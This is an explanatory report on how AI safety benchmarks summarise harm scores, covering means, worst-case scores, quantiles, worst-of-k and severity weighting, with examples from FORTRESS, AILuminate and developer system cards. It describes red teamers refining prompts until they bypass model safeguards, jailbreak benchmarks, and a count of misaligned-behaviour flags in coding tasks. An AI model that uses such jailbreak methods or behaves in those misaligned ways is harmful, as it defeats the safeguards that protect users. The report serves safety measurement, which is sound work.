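# Average and Tail-Risk Summaries of Harm across Test Prompts

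## How harm is scored across test prompts

A safety test of a language model measures how the model responds to harmful requests. The tester sends the model a fixed list of prompts and gives each response a harm score, from 0 for a harmless response to 1 for the most severe harm on the scale. People who have to compare two models, or decide whether to release one, usually want a single number, and they usually use the average score. Other summaries use only the most harmful response, or the worst few per cent. Different summaries can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model, but all of them are calculated from the individual harm scores, so the way testers produce those scores limits what any summary can mean.

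### From a prompt to a score

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, is an example of how testers develop prompts. Benchmarks are published tests with fixed prompts and scoring rules, and this one covers three areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; political violence and terrorism; and crime and fraud. Red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the 500 public prompts in about four weeks in spring 2025. They tried drafts on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, in roughly equal proportions, and revised each draft until it got past a model's safeguards. One of the milder prompts asks for a retelling of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston, set in the present day, in which the robbers disable modern security systems and get away. Each harmful prompt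 has a benign counterpart (here, a plain account of the robbery), which tests whether the model refuses too much and doesn't count toward the harm score.

An average over prompts that have already succeeded against at least one model estimates how well a model resists this kind of attack. Because these prompts are not a sample of what ordinary users type, the average does not estimate the share of harmful responses in daily use.

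The model then writes a response by randomly sampling one word or piece of a word at a time from probabilities that it computes as it goes, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a recipe on another. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable continuation, and higher settings make less probable ones more likely to be picked. Knight and colleagues ran most models at 0.7, and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, at 1.0.

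Then a judge, which may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, reads the response. Many judges return only a binary verdict, harmful or not. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 79% of 210 benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on such pass–fail proportions. Other judges return a graded score, which a tester can turn into a verdict by choosing a threshold. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a judge that gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and count a response as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. A response that scored 0.5 is then counted the same as a flat refusal, and the grades can't be recovered from the verdicts.

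### The FORTRESS scoring scheme

FORTRESS builds graded scores from yes/no questions. For each harmful prompt, the red teamers wrote a rubric of four to seven questions about what a response to that prompt might reveal. The published example is a four-question rubric for a chemical weapon request. It covers whether the response gives synthesis instructions, states specific quantities, lists the specialised equipment and details the reaction conditions.

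Three language models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer each question about each response, and the harm score is the share of questions to which at least two answer yes. Suppose all three answer yes on the synthesis instructions, two on the equipment, one on the quantities and none on the reaction conditions. Two of the four questions have a majority yes, so the response scores 0.5, or 50 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. The average of this score over all prompts is the tested model's average risk score, the benchmark's headline figure.

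Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard covers 1,010 prompts, including a private set. Among the 26 models in its named ranking, that average ranges from 12.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 74.39 for DeepSeek R1. The lowest score among the later entries is 8.24.

Knight and colleagues compared the panel's answers with human answers and found 89% agreement. When the panel's majority voted yes, the humans agreed 92% of the time, and the panel also voted yes on 94% of the questions that humans answered yes. These figures are good but slightly inflated, because the team removed the 60 rubrics with the least agreement between judges and humans before fixing the final dataset. One wrong majority on a four-question rubric changes that response's score by 0.25. Errors in both directions partly cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts, but they can cancel much less in a summary based on a handful of responses.

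Under the majority rule in FORTRESS, if one judge sees something alarming and answers yes but the other two answer no, the yes has no effect on the score. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), which scores social harms such as bias and misinformation on 901 prompts, also uses three language models as judges but combines their scores with a formula that favours the highest. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, the formula gives about 0.78, while the plain average is 0.33. The choice of rule matters most for responses that might be severe. Which rule is better depends on whether a judge who disagrees with the other two is usually mistaken or has usually noticed something they missed, and that has to be tested empirically.

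The share of questions can be weighted or unweighted. FORTRESS gives every question equal weight, so listing laboratory equipment adds as much to the score as describing the synthesis itself. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), an English–Korean successor, assigns a weight of 1 to generic information, 2 to concrete help with a plan, and 3 to details that enable immediate, high-severity outcomes or expose secret intelligence. In a rubric with one question of weight 3 and three of weight 1, a yes on the weight-3 question alone scores 3/6, or 0.5, and a yes on a single weight-1 question scores 1/6, or about 0.17. FORTRESS would score either one 0.25.

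The weights do not make scores comparable across prompts, however, because Lee and colleagues divide by the total weight of each prompt's own rubric. Any response with a yes on every question scores 1, even if all the questions concern generic information. A score of 1 therefore means only that the response is as harmful as its rubric can record. Two responses with that score, one about a common fraud and one about a nerve agent, may not be equally harmful, and no summary computed from the scores can recover the difference.

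### Two sources of variation

Once the judges have finished, the tester has a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each model. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, on a Stanford site, displays a real one: 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, against 81 models. (Its scale runs the other way, with 1 as the best score, so a reader must subtract each entry from 1 to get something like a harm score.)

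Scores in one column differ partly because the prompts differ. A model may refuse every request about explosives but comply with half of those about forged documents. Scores also differ because the model picks its words at random, so its responses to the same prompt vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls uncertainty from the choice of prompts "data noise" and uncertainty from the random response "prediction noise". The variances (average squared distances from the mean) of the two add up exactly to the total variance.

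Which sources of noise matter depends on what the tester wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency, separates a model's performance on the fixed set of test questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If only these 500 prompts matter, prediction noise is the only noise. If the prompts stand in for thousands of others that a red teamer might have written, a different 500 would have given a different result, and rerunning the same 500 cannot show how different.

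Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, directly measured how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. He ran 876 harmful prompts on four fairly small models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures, but 13% to 24% of prompts still received more than one label in the five runs at temperature 1.0, and 5% to 12% did at temperature 0. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature 0 to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

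Angell and colleagues point out that most safety tests sample only one or a few responses per prompt. Suppose one model always responds harmfully to 20 out of 1,000 prompts and never to the other 980, while another has a 2% chance of responding harmfully to each of the 1,000. With one response per prompt, the first model records 20 failures and the second about 20, and the individual scores don't show which kind of model produced them. Yet the first model's developer could find and repair its 20 weak spots, while a user of the second could get a harmful response to any of the prompts by asking often enough.

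These two models differ in their per-prompt failure probability, the chance that any one response to a given prompt is harmful. For the model with weak spots, this probability is either 0 or 1, depending on the prompt, while for the other it is 0.02 on every prompt. Estimating it requires sampling each prompt repeatedly. Repeated sampling also makes the average less noisy, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it for that purpose, but advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce noise. Wang gives a good reason for that advice. Lowering the temperature can change the mean as well as the noise, so the tester gets a less noisy measurement of something slightly different.

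### The distribution and its summaries

The scores, one per prompt, form a distribution that shows how many responses received each score, regardless of which prompt produced them. In safety tests of well-defended models, most responses typically score 0 and a few score higher. The most harmful responses form the tail. The tail level, written α, is the share of responses outside the tail, so α = 0.95 makes the tail the worst 5%.

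This report uses five summaries of such a distribution. The *mean harm* is the sum of the harm scores divided by the number of prompts. The *failure rate* is the share of responses whose harm score reaches a stated threshold. The *worst-case score*, or maximum, is the highest harm score among the responses tested. A *quantile*, known in finance as value-at-risk (VaR), is the smallest score that at least a share α of the responses do not exceed. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average harm score in the worst 1 − α share of responses. For the 901 prompts in SHARP, CVaR with α at 0.95 is the average harm score over about the 45 worst prompts.

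The mean averages all the scores, and the failure rate is the fraction of scores that exceed a threshold. The maximum depends only on the most harmful response. A quantile is the score at a chosen position in the ranking from least to most harmful. It does not reflect how severe the scores beyond that position are, whereas CVaR averages those scores.

### Three models with the same mean

The differences are easy to compute with three invented models. A tester sends each model the same 1,000 prompts and scores one response to each prompt. Every score is 0, 0.2 or 1.

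| | Responses scoring 0 | Responses scoring 0.2 | Responses scoring 1 | Sum of scores | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 980 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Model C | 920 | 75 | 5 | 20 | 0.02 |

On a FORTRESS rubric with five questions, a score of 0.2 would mean that the response revealed one of the five things the red teamer was worried about, and a score of 1 that it revealed all five. Model A reveals one item on each of 100 prompts, so its total harm is 100 × 0.2 = 20. Model B refuses more often than the other two, but its 20 failures are all complete, so its total is 20 × 1 = 20. Model C has 75 failures that score 0.2 and 5 that score 1, which add up to 15 + 5 = 20. Dividing each total by 1,000 prompts gives a mean harm of 0.02, so a leaderboard that ranks by the mean would list the three models as tied.

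## What the average measures and what it hides

The tie between models A, B and C may look like a mistake, but there are circumstances in which it is exactly right.

### The case for the mean

Suppose a company will use one of the three models to answer a million requests. If the test prompts are a fair sample of those requests, each response produces 0.02 units of harm on average, so the expected total is 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 units whichever model the company picks. If harm scores are also proportional to real harm, so that a response scoring 1 does five times as much damage as one scoring 0.2, a company that cares only about the expected total harm has no reason to prefer one model to another.

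Unlike the maximum or a quantile, the mean can be multiplied by the number of prompts to estimate total harm. A tester who knows the mean for each topic and how often users raise it can also calculate the overall mean exactly.

Yu and colleagues do this kind of calculation in dollars. On HarmBench, an older safety benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright requests. They multiply that rate by the share of queries that try to get past safeguards (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (about 0.2%), the yearly queries on a medium-sized platform (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591). The result is about $14,000 a year, which they offer only as an order of magnitude. The first four factors imply one lawsuit every two years or so. With damages near the top of their range, at $2.9 million a case, the same failure rate would cost over $1 million a year. Only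 the first of the five factors comes from the safety test, and the others can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The total potential harm can differ greatly between models with the same test result. Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the "good" threshold 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times larger for gpt-5.6-sol, because the team put its share of use at 59% and claude-sonnet-5's at 3%. Use differed about twentyfold, so each conversation with gpt-5.6-sol carried somewhat less potential harm. A public health official would want the total, but a tester comparing the models should use the figure per conversation.

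### Do the prompts represent real use?

Test prompts usually don't resemble real use, and benchmark designers tend to admit it. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, states on its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, that experts wrote the prompts and that they "are not real prompts". Real conversations also go back and forth, whereas 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test single exchanges.

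How designers select prompts can take a test further from ordinary use. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, study jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. They tried about 12,000 plain requests on 12 models and kept only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, favouring requests that most of the other models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 requests for each of eleven hazards, preferring short and direct ones. This is a sensible way to find requests worth disguising, but, as Maple and colleagues point out, the resulting 264 are not a random sample of each hazard.

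When the team sent these requests undisguised to eight models, 11.08% of the responses broke the benchmark's rules. Each hazard has the same number of prompts, so this figure is a plain average of eleven rates. The rate was 1.56% for violent crimes (3 of 192 responses) and 20.31% for sexual content (39 of 192). If nine in ten real harmful requests concerned sexual content and the rest violent crime, the same models would average 18.4%. With the proportions reversed, they would average 3.4%.

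Yu and colleagues recommend correcting for this by multiplying each topic's failure rate by how common the topic is in real use. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. In WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm comes up in about 5 queries per 10,000 and hate in about 14. The estimated rate of harmful answers is therefore about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, a proportionally much larger difference than the one between the failure rates.

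The correction depends on accurate usage figures. The same calculation covers violence and sexual content, which Haiku refused at similar rates (80.6% and 84.8%). The printed frequencies for these two topics, 0.79% and 5.93%, seem to be swapped, because the published results follow only if they are exchanged. Violence accounts for about ten times as many harmful answers as sexual content if the frequencies are exchanged, but about a sixth as many if they are used as printed. Chat logs also contain few of the rare, determined attackers whom some tests are designed to detect.

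The mix of prompts can change a mean even when the model stays the same. Suppose a tester adds 9,000 requests for recipes and homework help to model B's test, and the model answers all of them harmlessly. The harm scores still add up to 20, but the tester now divides by 10,000, so dilution lowers the mean from 0.02 to 0.002. The model still fails completely when anyone sends one of the 20 prompts it failed on before.

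If the 10,000 prompts match what users send, the diluted mean of 0.002 is the correct average per request, and 0.02 was too high. Dilution misleads people who treat the mean as a fixed property of the model or compare means from different prompt sets. If the three models all answer every new prompt in the same longer test harmlessly, their means all drop to 0.002 and remain tied.

In AILuminate, for example, the grades "Very Good", "Good", "Fair" and "Poor" depend on how a system's rate of violating responses compares with that of a reference system. Adding prompts that both systems answer harmlessly lowers both rates in proportion, so these grades hardly change. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses, whatever the reference system does. Model B, with violations on 20 of 1,000 prompts, would earn that grade if the tester added just over 19,000 prompts it answers harmlessly.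 A developer can't do this because MLCommons keeps an official prompt set, but the 0.1% threshold has a definite meaning only for that set.

### Are the scores proportional to harm?

One score of 1 adds as much to an average as five scores of 0.2, so model B's 20 complete answers count the same as model A's 100 partial ones. On the *Fortress* leaderboard from Knight and colleagues, o3-mini averages 30.05 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 30.41, and the two share a rank. Either model could have reached its average by revealing a little on most prompts or everything on fewer than a third of them.

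An average gives five responses that each score 1 for harm the same weight as one response that scores 5, which is probably wrong for many dangerous requests. A response with all five parts of a weapon recipe may be usable, while one part from each of five unrelated recipes is probably useless. For insults or petty fraud, five small harms may well add up to one larger harm. The choice of scale cannot settle the ethical question of whether any number of mild harms should outweigh a catastrophe.

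A separate problem is that a response about a common fraud and one about a nerve agent can both get the top score of 1. A longer scale doesn't necessarily help. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that combines images with text, has GPT-4o rate the severity of each prompt's underlying intent from 0 to 10. Minor, reversible harm gets 1 to 3, irreversible but non-lethal harm gets 4 to 6, and everything lethal or catastrophic gets 7 to 10. If intent to kill one person scores 7 and intent to carry out a mass-casualty attack scores 10, ten prompts of the first kind add as much to a total as seven of the second.

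The harm also depends on who reads the response. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges rate how likely a response is to harm a particular user, on a scale from 1 to 7. Advice to take on major debt gets a 7 if the user has no income, but it might suit someone with a good salary. A single score for the text cannot be proportional to the harm in both cases.

Judge errors also distort the mean, and for a well-defended model they mostly raise it. Model B gives 980 harmless responses. If a judge wrongly scores 1% of them as 1, the total rises by about 10 from 20, and the mean rises from 0.02 to 0.03. Real judges can err much more often. Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels and found that it flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violating and passed 16.4% of violating ones as safe. Those error rates can't apply unchanged to the whole benchmark, because the judge flagged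 less than 20% of all responses there, and the team warns against treating its absolute rates as precise.

One partial remedy is to publish the components of the mean separately. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports how often a model fails to comply, how severe its compliant answers are on average, and the expected harm that results from combining the two. The same split for the three invented models looks like this:

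| | Responses scoring above 0 | Average score of those responses | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Model C | 8% | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Model B now stands out because its failures are few but severe. Model C still looks much like model A because its 5 complete failures are averaged with 75 mild ones. The split is still useful because its two components can move in opposite directions. *HarmProfile*, a dataset of failures by leading models, found that failures became more harmful and more varied as models became more capable. A new model could therefore fail less often than its predecessor and still have a higher mean harm.

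### Severity weights

A tester who thinks that severe failures count for too little can simply give them a larger score. If a complete failure scores 100 instead of 1 and the mild failures stay at 0.2, the means change as follows:

- Model A: 100 × 0.2 = 20, and 20 / 1,000 = 0.02
- Model B: 20 × 100 = 2,000, and 2,000 / 1,000 = 2
- Model C: 75 × 0.2 + 5 × 100 = 515, and 515 / 1,000 = 0.515

The models no longer tie, even though the summary is still a mean. Any score above 1 for a complete failure would rank model A safest, C second and B worst. If a complete failure scores *w*, model A's mean stays at 0.02, model B's is 0.02*w* and model C's is 0.015 + 0.005*w*.

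The exact weight matters more when one model has many more mild failures. Suppose model A had 300 mild failures instead of 100, for a mean of 0.06. It would then look worse than model B if *w* were below 3 and better if *w* were above 3. Two testers who chose different values of *w* could disagree about which model was safer, and they could not resolve the disagreement from the responses alone.

Large weights also make the mean depend on very few responses, which increases its sampling error. At a weight of 100, model C's 5 severe failures account for 97% of its mean. If the judge mistook one harmless response from model A for a severe failure, model A's mean would rise from 0.02 to 0.12.

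Few benchmarks have severity levels to weight. Yu and colleagues hand-coded the 210 benchmarks in their review for the risks they cover, how they quantify risk, and how their scores relate to the real world. To assess how benchmarks quantify risk, they used the engineering definition, which combines the probability of a failure with the severity of its consequences. Of the 210, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues caution that their counts show trends rather than precise measurements, but 14 out of 210 is low enough that some miscoding would hardly matter.

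Their review ends with ten recommendations. They ask designers to state whether a severity scale has equal steps, steps that grow by multiples, or a level that marks a catastrophe, and they point to trauma medicine and computer security as fields with established severity scales. They prefer to call a share of test prompts an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", and they want its uncertainty stated. For their own mental health benchmark, they took four levels from a clinical assessment tool and asked experts to weight them. The weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the highest level counts ten times as much as the lowest level above zero, compared with three times if the levels were scored 0, 1, 2 and 3.

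Weights can also reflect what the user asked for, which helps when response scores have hit their ceiling. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, uses the formula

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E is how easily someone could carry out the answer, and N is how much new risk it adds, each from 1 to 4. A full answer to the most severe question scores 5 × 1 × 8/8 = 5, and a vague answer to the same question scores 1.25. A full answer to the mildest question scores 1, slightly less than the vague answer to the severe one.

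This scale separates responses that a 0-to-1 scale would merge, but it still compresses the differences in harm between them. The lowest score for a non-refusal is 0.25 and the highest is 5, so the worst possible response counts as much as 20 of the most trivial ones. If real harms differ by a factor of thousands, the average will understate the worst of them, and only much steeper weights would correct that.

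### How easily could a user carry it out?

Severity weights leave out whether anyone could act on the response. Instructions for a nuclear weapon are about as severe as instructions can be, but almost nobody has the material or the equipment. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, therefore propose multiplying the two:

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries it out, given the response

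This probability is assumed to fall as the cost of carrying out the instructions rises, where cost covers expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. A language model labeled both severity and cost on five-point scales, and people checked a sample of the cost labels.

Chen and colleagues compared harmful prompts from real conversations with those in four benchmarks. The average cost was 1.35 in one collection of real conversations and 1.13 in another, and about 1.5 times as high in the benchmarks. People who misuse chatbots mostly ask for things that are easy to do, and the benchmarks contain too many elaborate projects.

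This matters for the mean because models seem to refuse elaborate requests more reliably. Among requests at severity level 3, one of OpenAI's open-weight models complied with 34.4% of the least elaborate and none of the most elaborate. An average over elaborate prompts would make such a model look safer than it is against the harmful requests it is most likely to receive.

One weakness of the proposal is that its definition doesn't specify how fast probability falls as cost rises, which can affect how two responses rank. The severity scale matters even more. Suppose a catastrophic plan has severity 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, while a plan for a common crime has severity 2 and a 1 in 10 chance. Their expected harms are 0.005 and 0.2, so the crime looks 40 times worse. If the catastrophe is actually a million times as bad as the crime, instead of 2.5 times, its expected harm becomes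 2,000 and the comparison reverses. Multiplying by a small probability makes sense only if the severity scale is wide enough to reflect how much worse a catastrophe is.

Chen and colleagues also attach the cost label to the prompt in their experiments, so a vague outline and a detailed protocol get the same cost if they answer the same request. But a good protocol may be what makes a difficult project feasible. SciHazard avoids this problem because its judges rate how easily someone could carry out the response itself.

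### What benchmarks and developers report

The headline numbers of 2026 are still mostly plain rates, like those of the 79% of benchmarks in the review that rely on pass–fail proportions. AILuminate bases its grades on the percentage of violating responses, and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* notes that no system has yet earned an "Excellent". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings the grades to a wider audience, reporting that several leading models got "Very Good" or "Good" in ordinary use and that all the models tested did worse under attack.

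The newer jailbreak benchmark collects graded scores but leaves them out of its headline figure. For most hazards, the judge rates each response from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and, separately, on how much practical help it gives. A 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. A response that only endorses a crime therefore counts the same as one that gives a workable plan for it, while a response that gives only neutral background information counts as harmless.

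The overall rate also mixes hazards that behave differently. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreaks raised the average share of violating responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. For violent crimes the rate rose more than tenfold, from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Anyone who read only the overall figures would miss that the attacks worked best on some of the most serious topics.

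Anthropic usually reports the harmless response rate, the percentage of harmful requests to which the model responds harmlessly. The 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 later scored 99.78%, and one commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, called the test saturated, meaning that scores were too close to 100% to show much further progress.

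Rates this close to 100% make large differences in failures look small. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate as 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Failures therefore rose from about 0.8% of responses to 2.2%, nearly three times as many. Anthropic's September 2026 card says that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Whether that is a serious step back depends on what the additional responses contained, which a rate cannot show.

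OpenAI deals with saturation by using harder prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of responses that OpenAI's safety policies allow, on conversations built around cases that its existing models had handled poorly. Leaving out easy prompts reverses dilution and raises the average harm. If a tester removed 900 of the prompts that model B answers harmlessly, model B's mean would rise from 0.02 to 0.2. OpenAI accordingly warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". These error rates are useful for comparing Astra with earlier models on the same prompts, but multiplying them by the number of ChatGPT queries would greatly overstate the harm.

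The same card also reports a count based on severity. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted the flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour. Astra received roughly half as many as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mild failures do not add to this count. For the three invented models, counting only the responses that score 1 gives 0 for model A, 20 for model B and 5 for model C.

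## Worst-case scores and quantiles

A tester can distinguish the three invented models by counting complete failures, but must first decide which scores to count, a decision the worst-case score doesn't require.

### The maximum

The maximum is 0.2 for model A and 1 for models B and C. If one complete weapon recipe is enough to stop a release, the tester needs to know nothing else, because it hardly matters whether the model gave the recipe away once or 20 times. (Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is known in decision theory as maximin.)

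For most other decisions, the maximum discards too much information. Model B fails completely on 20 prompts and model C on 5, yet both have a maximum of 1. If model C's developer fixed four of those five failures, its maximum would still be 1.

The maximum also depends on how long the test is. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of failing completely on each prompt. The chance of at least one complete failure among *n* prompts is

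1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This comes to about 10% for 100 prompts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Two testers could report worst-case scores of 0 and 1 for the same model just because one used more prompts. Adding prompts can raise the maximum but never lower it. A developer therefore can't bring it down by adding harmless requests for recipes or homework help, but could keep it low by testing fewer prompts.

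*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) measured this effect on five early language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model wrote 10,000 short passages without any prompt, and the commercial classifier Perspective API rated how likely each passage was to be toxic (rude or disrespectful), from 0 to 1. The team drew many random samples of each size from these passages and averaged the highest scores. For GPT-2, the average maximum was 0.44 in samples of 25 passages and 0.65 in samples of 100. Most of the five models passed 0.9 within 1,000 passages. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the tester states how many responses it came from.

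### False alarms

A judge's mistakes can raise the worst-case score just as rare failures do. If a judge wrongly gives a score of 1 to 0.1% of harmless responses, a model that answers 1,000 prompts harmlessly will still get a worst-case score of 1 in 63% of tests. The same errors would raise its mean by only 0.001. If a judge flagged more than a third of safe responses, as the one that Maple and colleagues checked did, the worst-case score would be 1 for practically any model.

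The errors can also be systematic. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers overrate text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Three members of the team rated 100 GPT-2 passages and found 80% agreement with the classifier. Such errors matter more when taking the maximum, because overrated passages are more likely than others to have the highest score.

False alarms in the maximum take little work to check. A person can read the responses from the highest score down and stop at the first one that is actually severe. With an error rate of 0.1% and 3,000 harmless responses, that means reading about three false alarms. This check doesn't help with the opposite error, since a severe response that the judge scored 0 is at the bottom of the ranking.

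### The worst of k responses

So far each prompt has had one response. A user who gets a refusal can ask again, and a tester can imitate that by sampling *k* responses to each prompt, keeping the highest harm score for each prompt, and averaging these maxima over all the prompts:

worst-of-k = (1/n) × Σ max(score of response 1, …, score of response k)

The sum runs over the *n* prompts. The result estimates how harmful the worst response would be if someone picked a test prompt at random and sent it *k* times.

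The order of the two steps matters, as the two models from the first section with different per-prompt failure probabilities illustrate. With 10 responses per prompt and a score of 1 for each failure, the possible summaries are:

| | Always fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts | Fails 2% of the time on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all responses | 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Maximum for each prompt, then mean over prompts | 0.02 | about 0.18 |
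| Mean for each prompt, then maximum over prompts | 1 | usually 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Maximum of all responses | 1 | 1 |

For the second model, the chance of at least one failure in 10 attempts at a prompt is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. The first model always gives the same response to a given prompt, so asking again makes no difference. If the tester first takes the maximum over each prompt's responses, the second model looks nine times worse. If the tester first averages each prompt's responses, the first model looks worse, because some prompts make it fail every time. A tester worried about persistent users should take the maximum first. Averaging first is better for finding prompts that an attacker could publish and others could reuse.

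Gehman and colleagues used the worst of *k* in 2020 and called it "expected maximum toxicity". They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had the five models continue the first half 25 times. For non-toxic beginnings, the average maximum was between 0.49 and 0.58, depending on the model, and 44% to 60% of these beginnings led to at least one toxic continuation (0.5 or higher). *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test, reports both this measure and the plain average, but uses 10 continuations instead of 25, so its maxima would be lower than those of the 2020 test even for identical models and prompts.

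A difference in *k* also affects a comparison within the 2020 study, which tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One of them, PPLM, steers the model while it writes. It took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the team drew only 10 continuations per prompt. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had the lowest expected maximum toxicity, at 0.32. Further training on non-toxic text came second at 0.37, but its maximum was taken over 25 continuations per prompt, which gave it more chances to produce a toxic one.

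PPLM produced a toxic continuation at least once in 10 attempts for 17% of the beginnings, and further training did so in 25 attempts for 23%. If every beginning were equally risky, PPLM's rate would rise to 37% in 25 attempts. If instead some beginnings always produced toxic text and the others never did, it would stay at 17%. The 23% for further training lies between these two figures, so we can't tell from the published results which method was better.

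### Worst-at-k in medicine

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applied the idea to medical advice under the name "worst-at-k". The benchmark consists of 5,000 health conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians. Its scores measure quality, so the worst response has the lowest score, and worst-at-k falls as *k* grows. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower than those averages.

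In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to six models. They chose 60 cases, drew 10 responses per case from each model, and calculated the expected lowest score among *k* of the 10. Scores run from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for *k* up to 3 and about 0.4 at *k* = 10, while o3 was already near 0.4 at *k* = 5. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds by *k* = 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did badly throughout the benchmark, scored below 0.1 at *k* = 10. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, did best, and its score fell by about a third.

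There are reasons to be careful with this ranking. Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT, employs several members of the team, including the first author. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the six models tested. On 411 grading decisions in oncology, R1 agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.601 versus 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the physicians often disagreed, and the lowest of 10 scores will often be one on which the judge was unusually harsh.

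Worst-at-*k* can only fall or stay level as *k* grows, so a fall doesn't by itself mean that a model is unreliable. Models differ in how quickly their scores fall. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, counts a problem as solved only if all *k* sampled answers are correct. For one model, the score dropped from 70.42% to 44.38% as *k* rose to 16. *CARM* draws the *k* with replacement from 16 original answers, so a problem with *c* correct answers contributes (*c*/16)ᵏ on average. At *k* = 16, a problem with 15 correct answers contributes 0.36 and one with 8 contributes almost nothing.

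When the same arithmetic is applied to harm, a large *k* makes rare failures count almost as much as certain ones. If a model fails on a prompt in 1% of attempts, that prompt contributes 0.01 to the mean but 0.63 to the worst of 100. As *k* grows further, the worst-of-*k* of a pass–fail score approaches the share of prompts on which the model can ever fail. A sensible *k* is therefore the number of attempts a real user is likely to make, but few testers know that number.

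The choice can also change how models compare. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) requires a model to follow *k* differently worded versions of an instruction. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini looked similar for small *k*, but GPT-4.1-mini was more reliable for large *k*. Repeating one prompt cannot show how a model responds to rewording, since the model might refuse a request a hundred times and comply with a paraphrase. *CARM* warns against reading worst-of-k as a measure of robustness to adversarial changes.

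*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved tasks more reliably across repeated attempts on every benchmark except HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where there was no clear gain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of two models with similar means but very different spreads. On one task, GPT-5 averaged 0.844 over ten runs and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.869. GPT-5 had six perfect runs and one that scored 0, while Claude Fable 5 had no perfect runs and never scored below 0.824.

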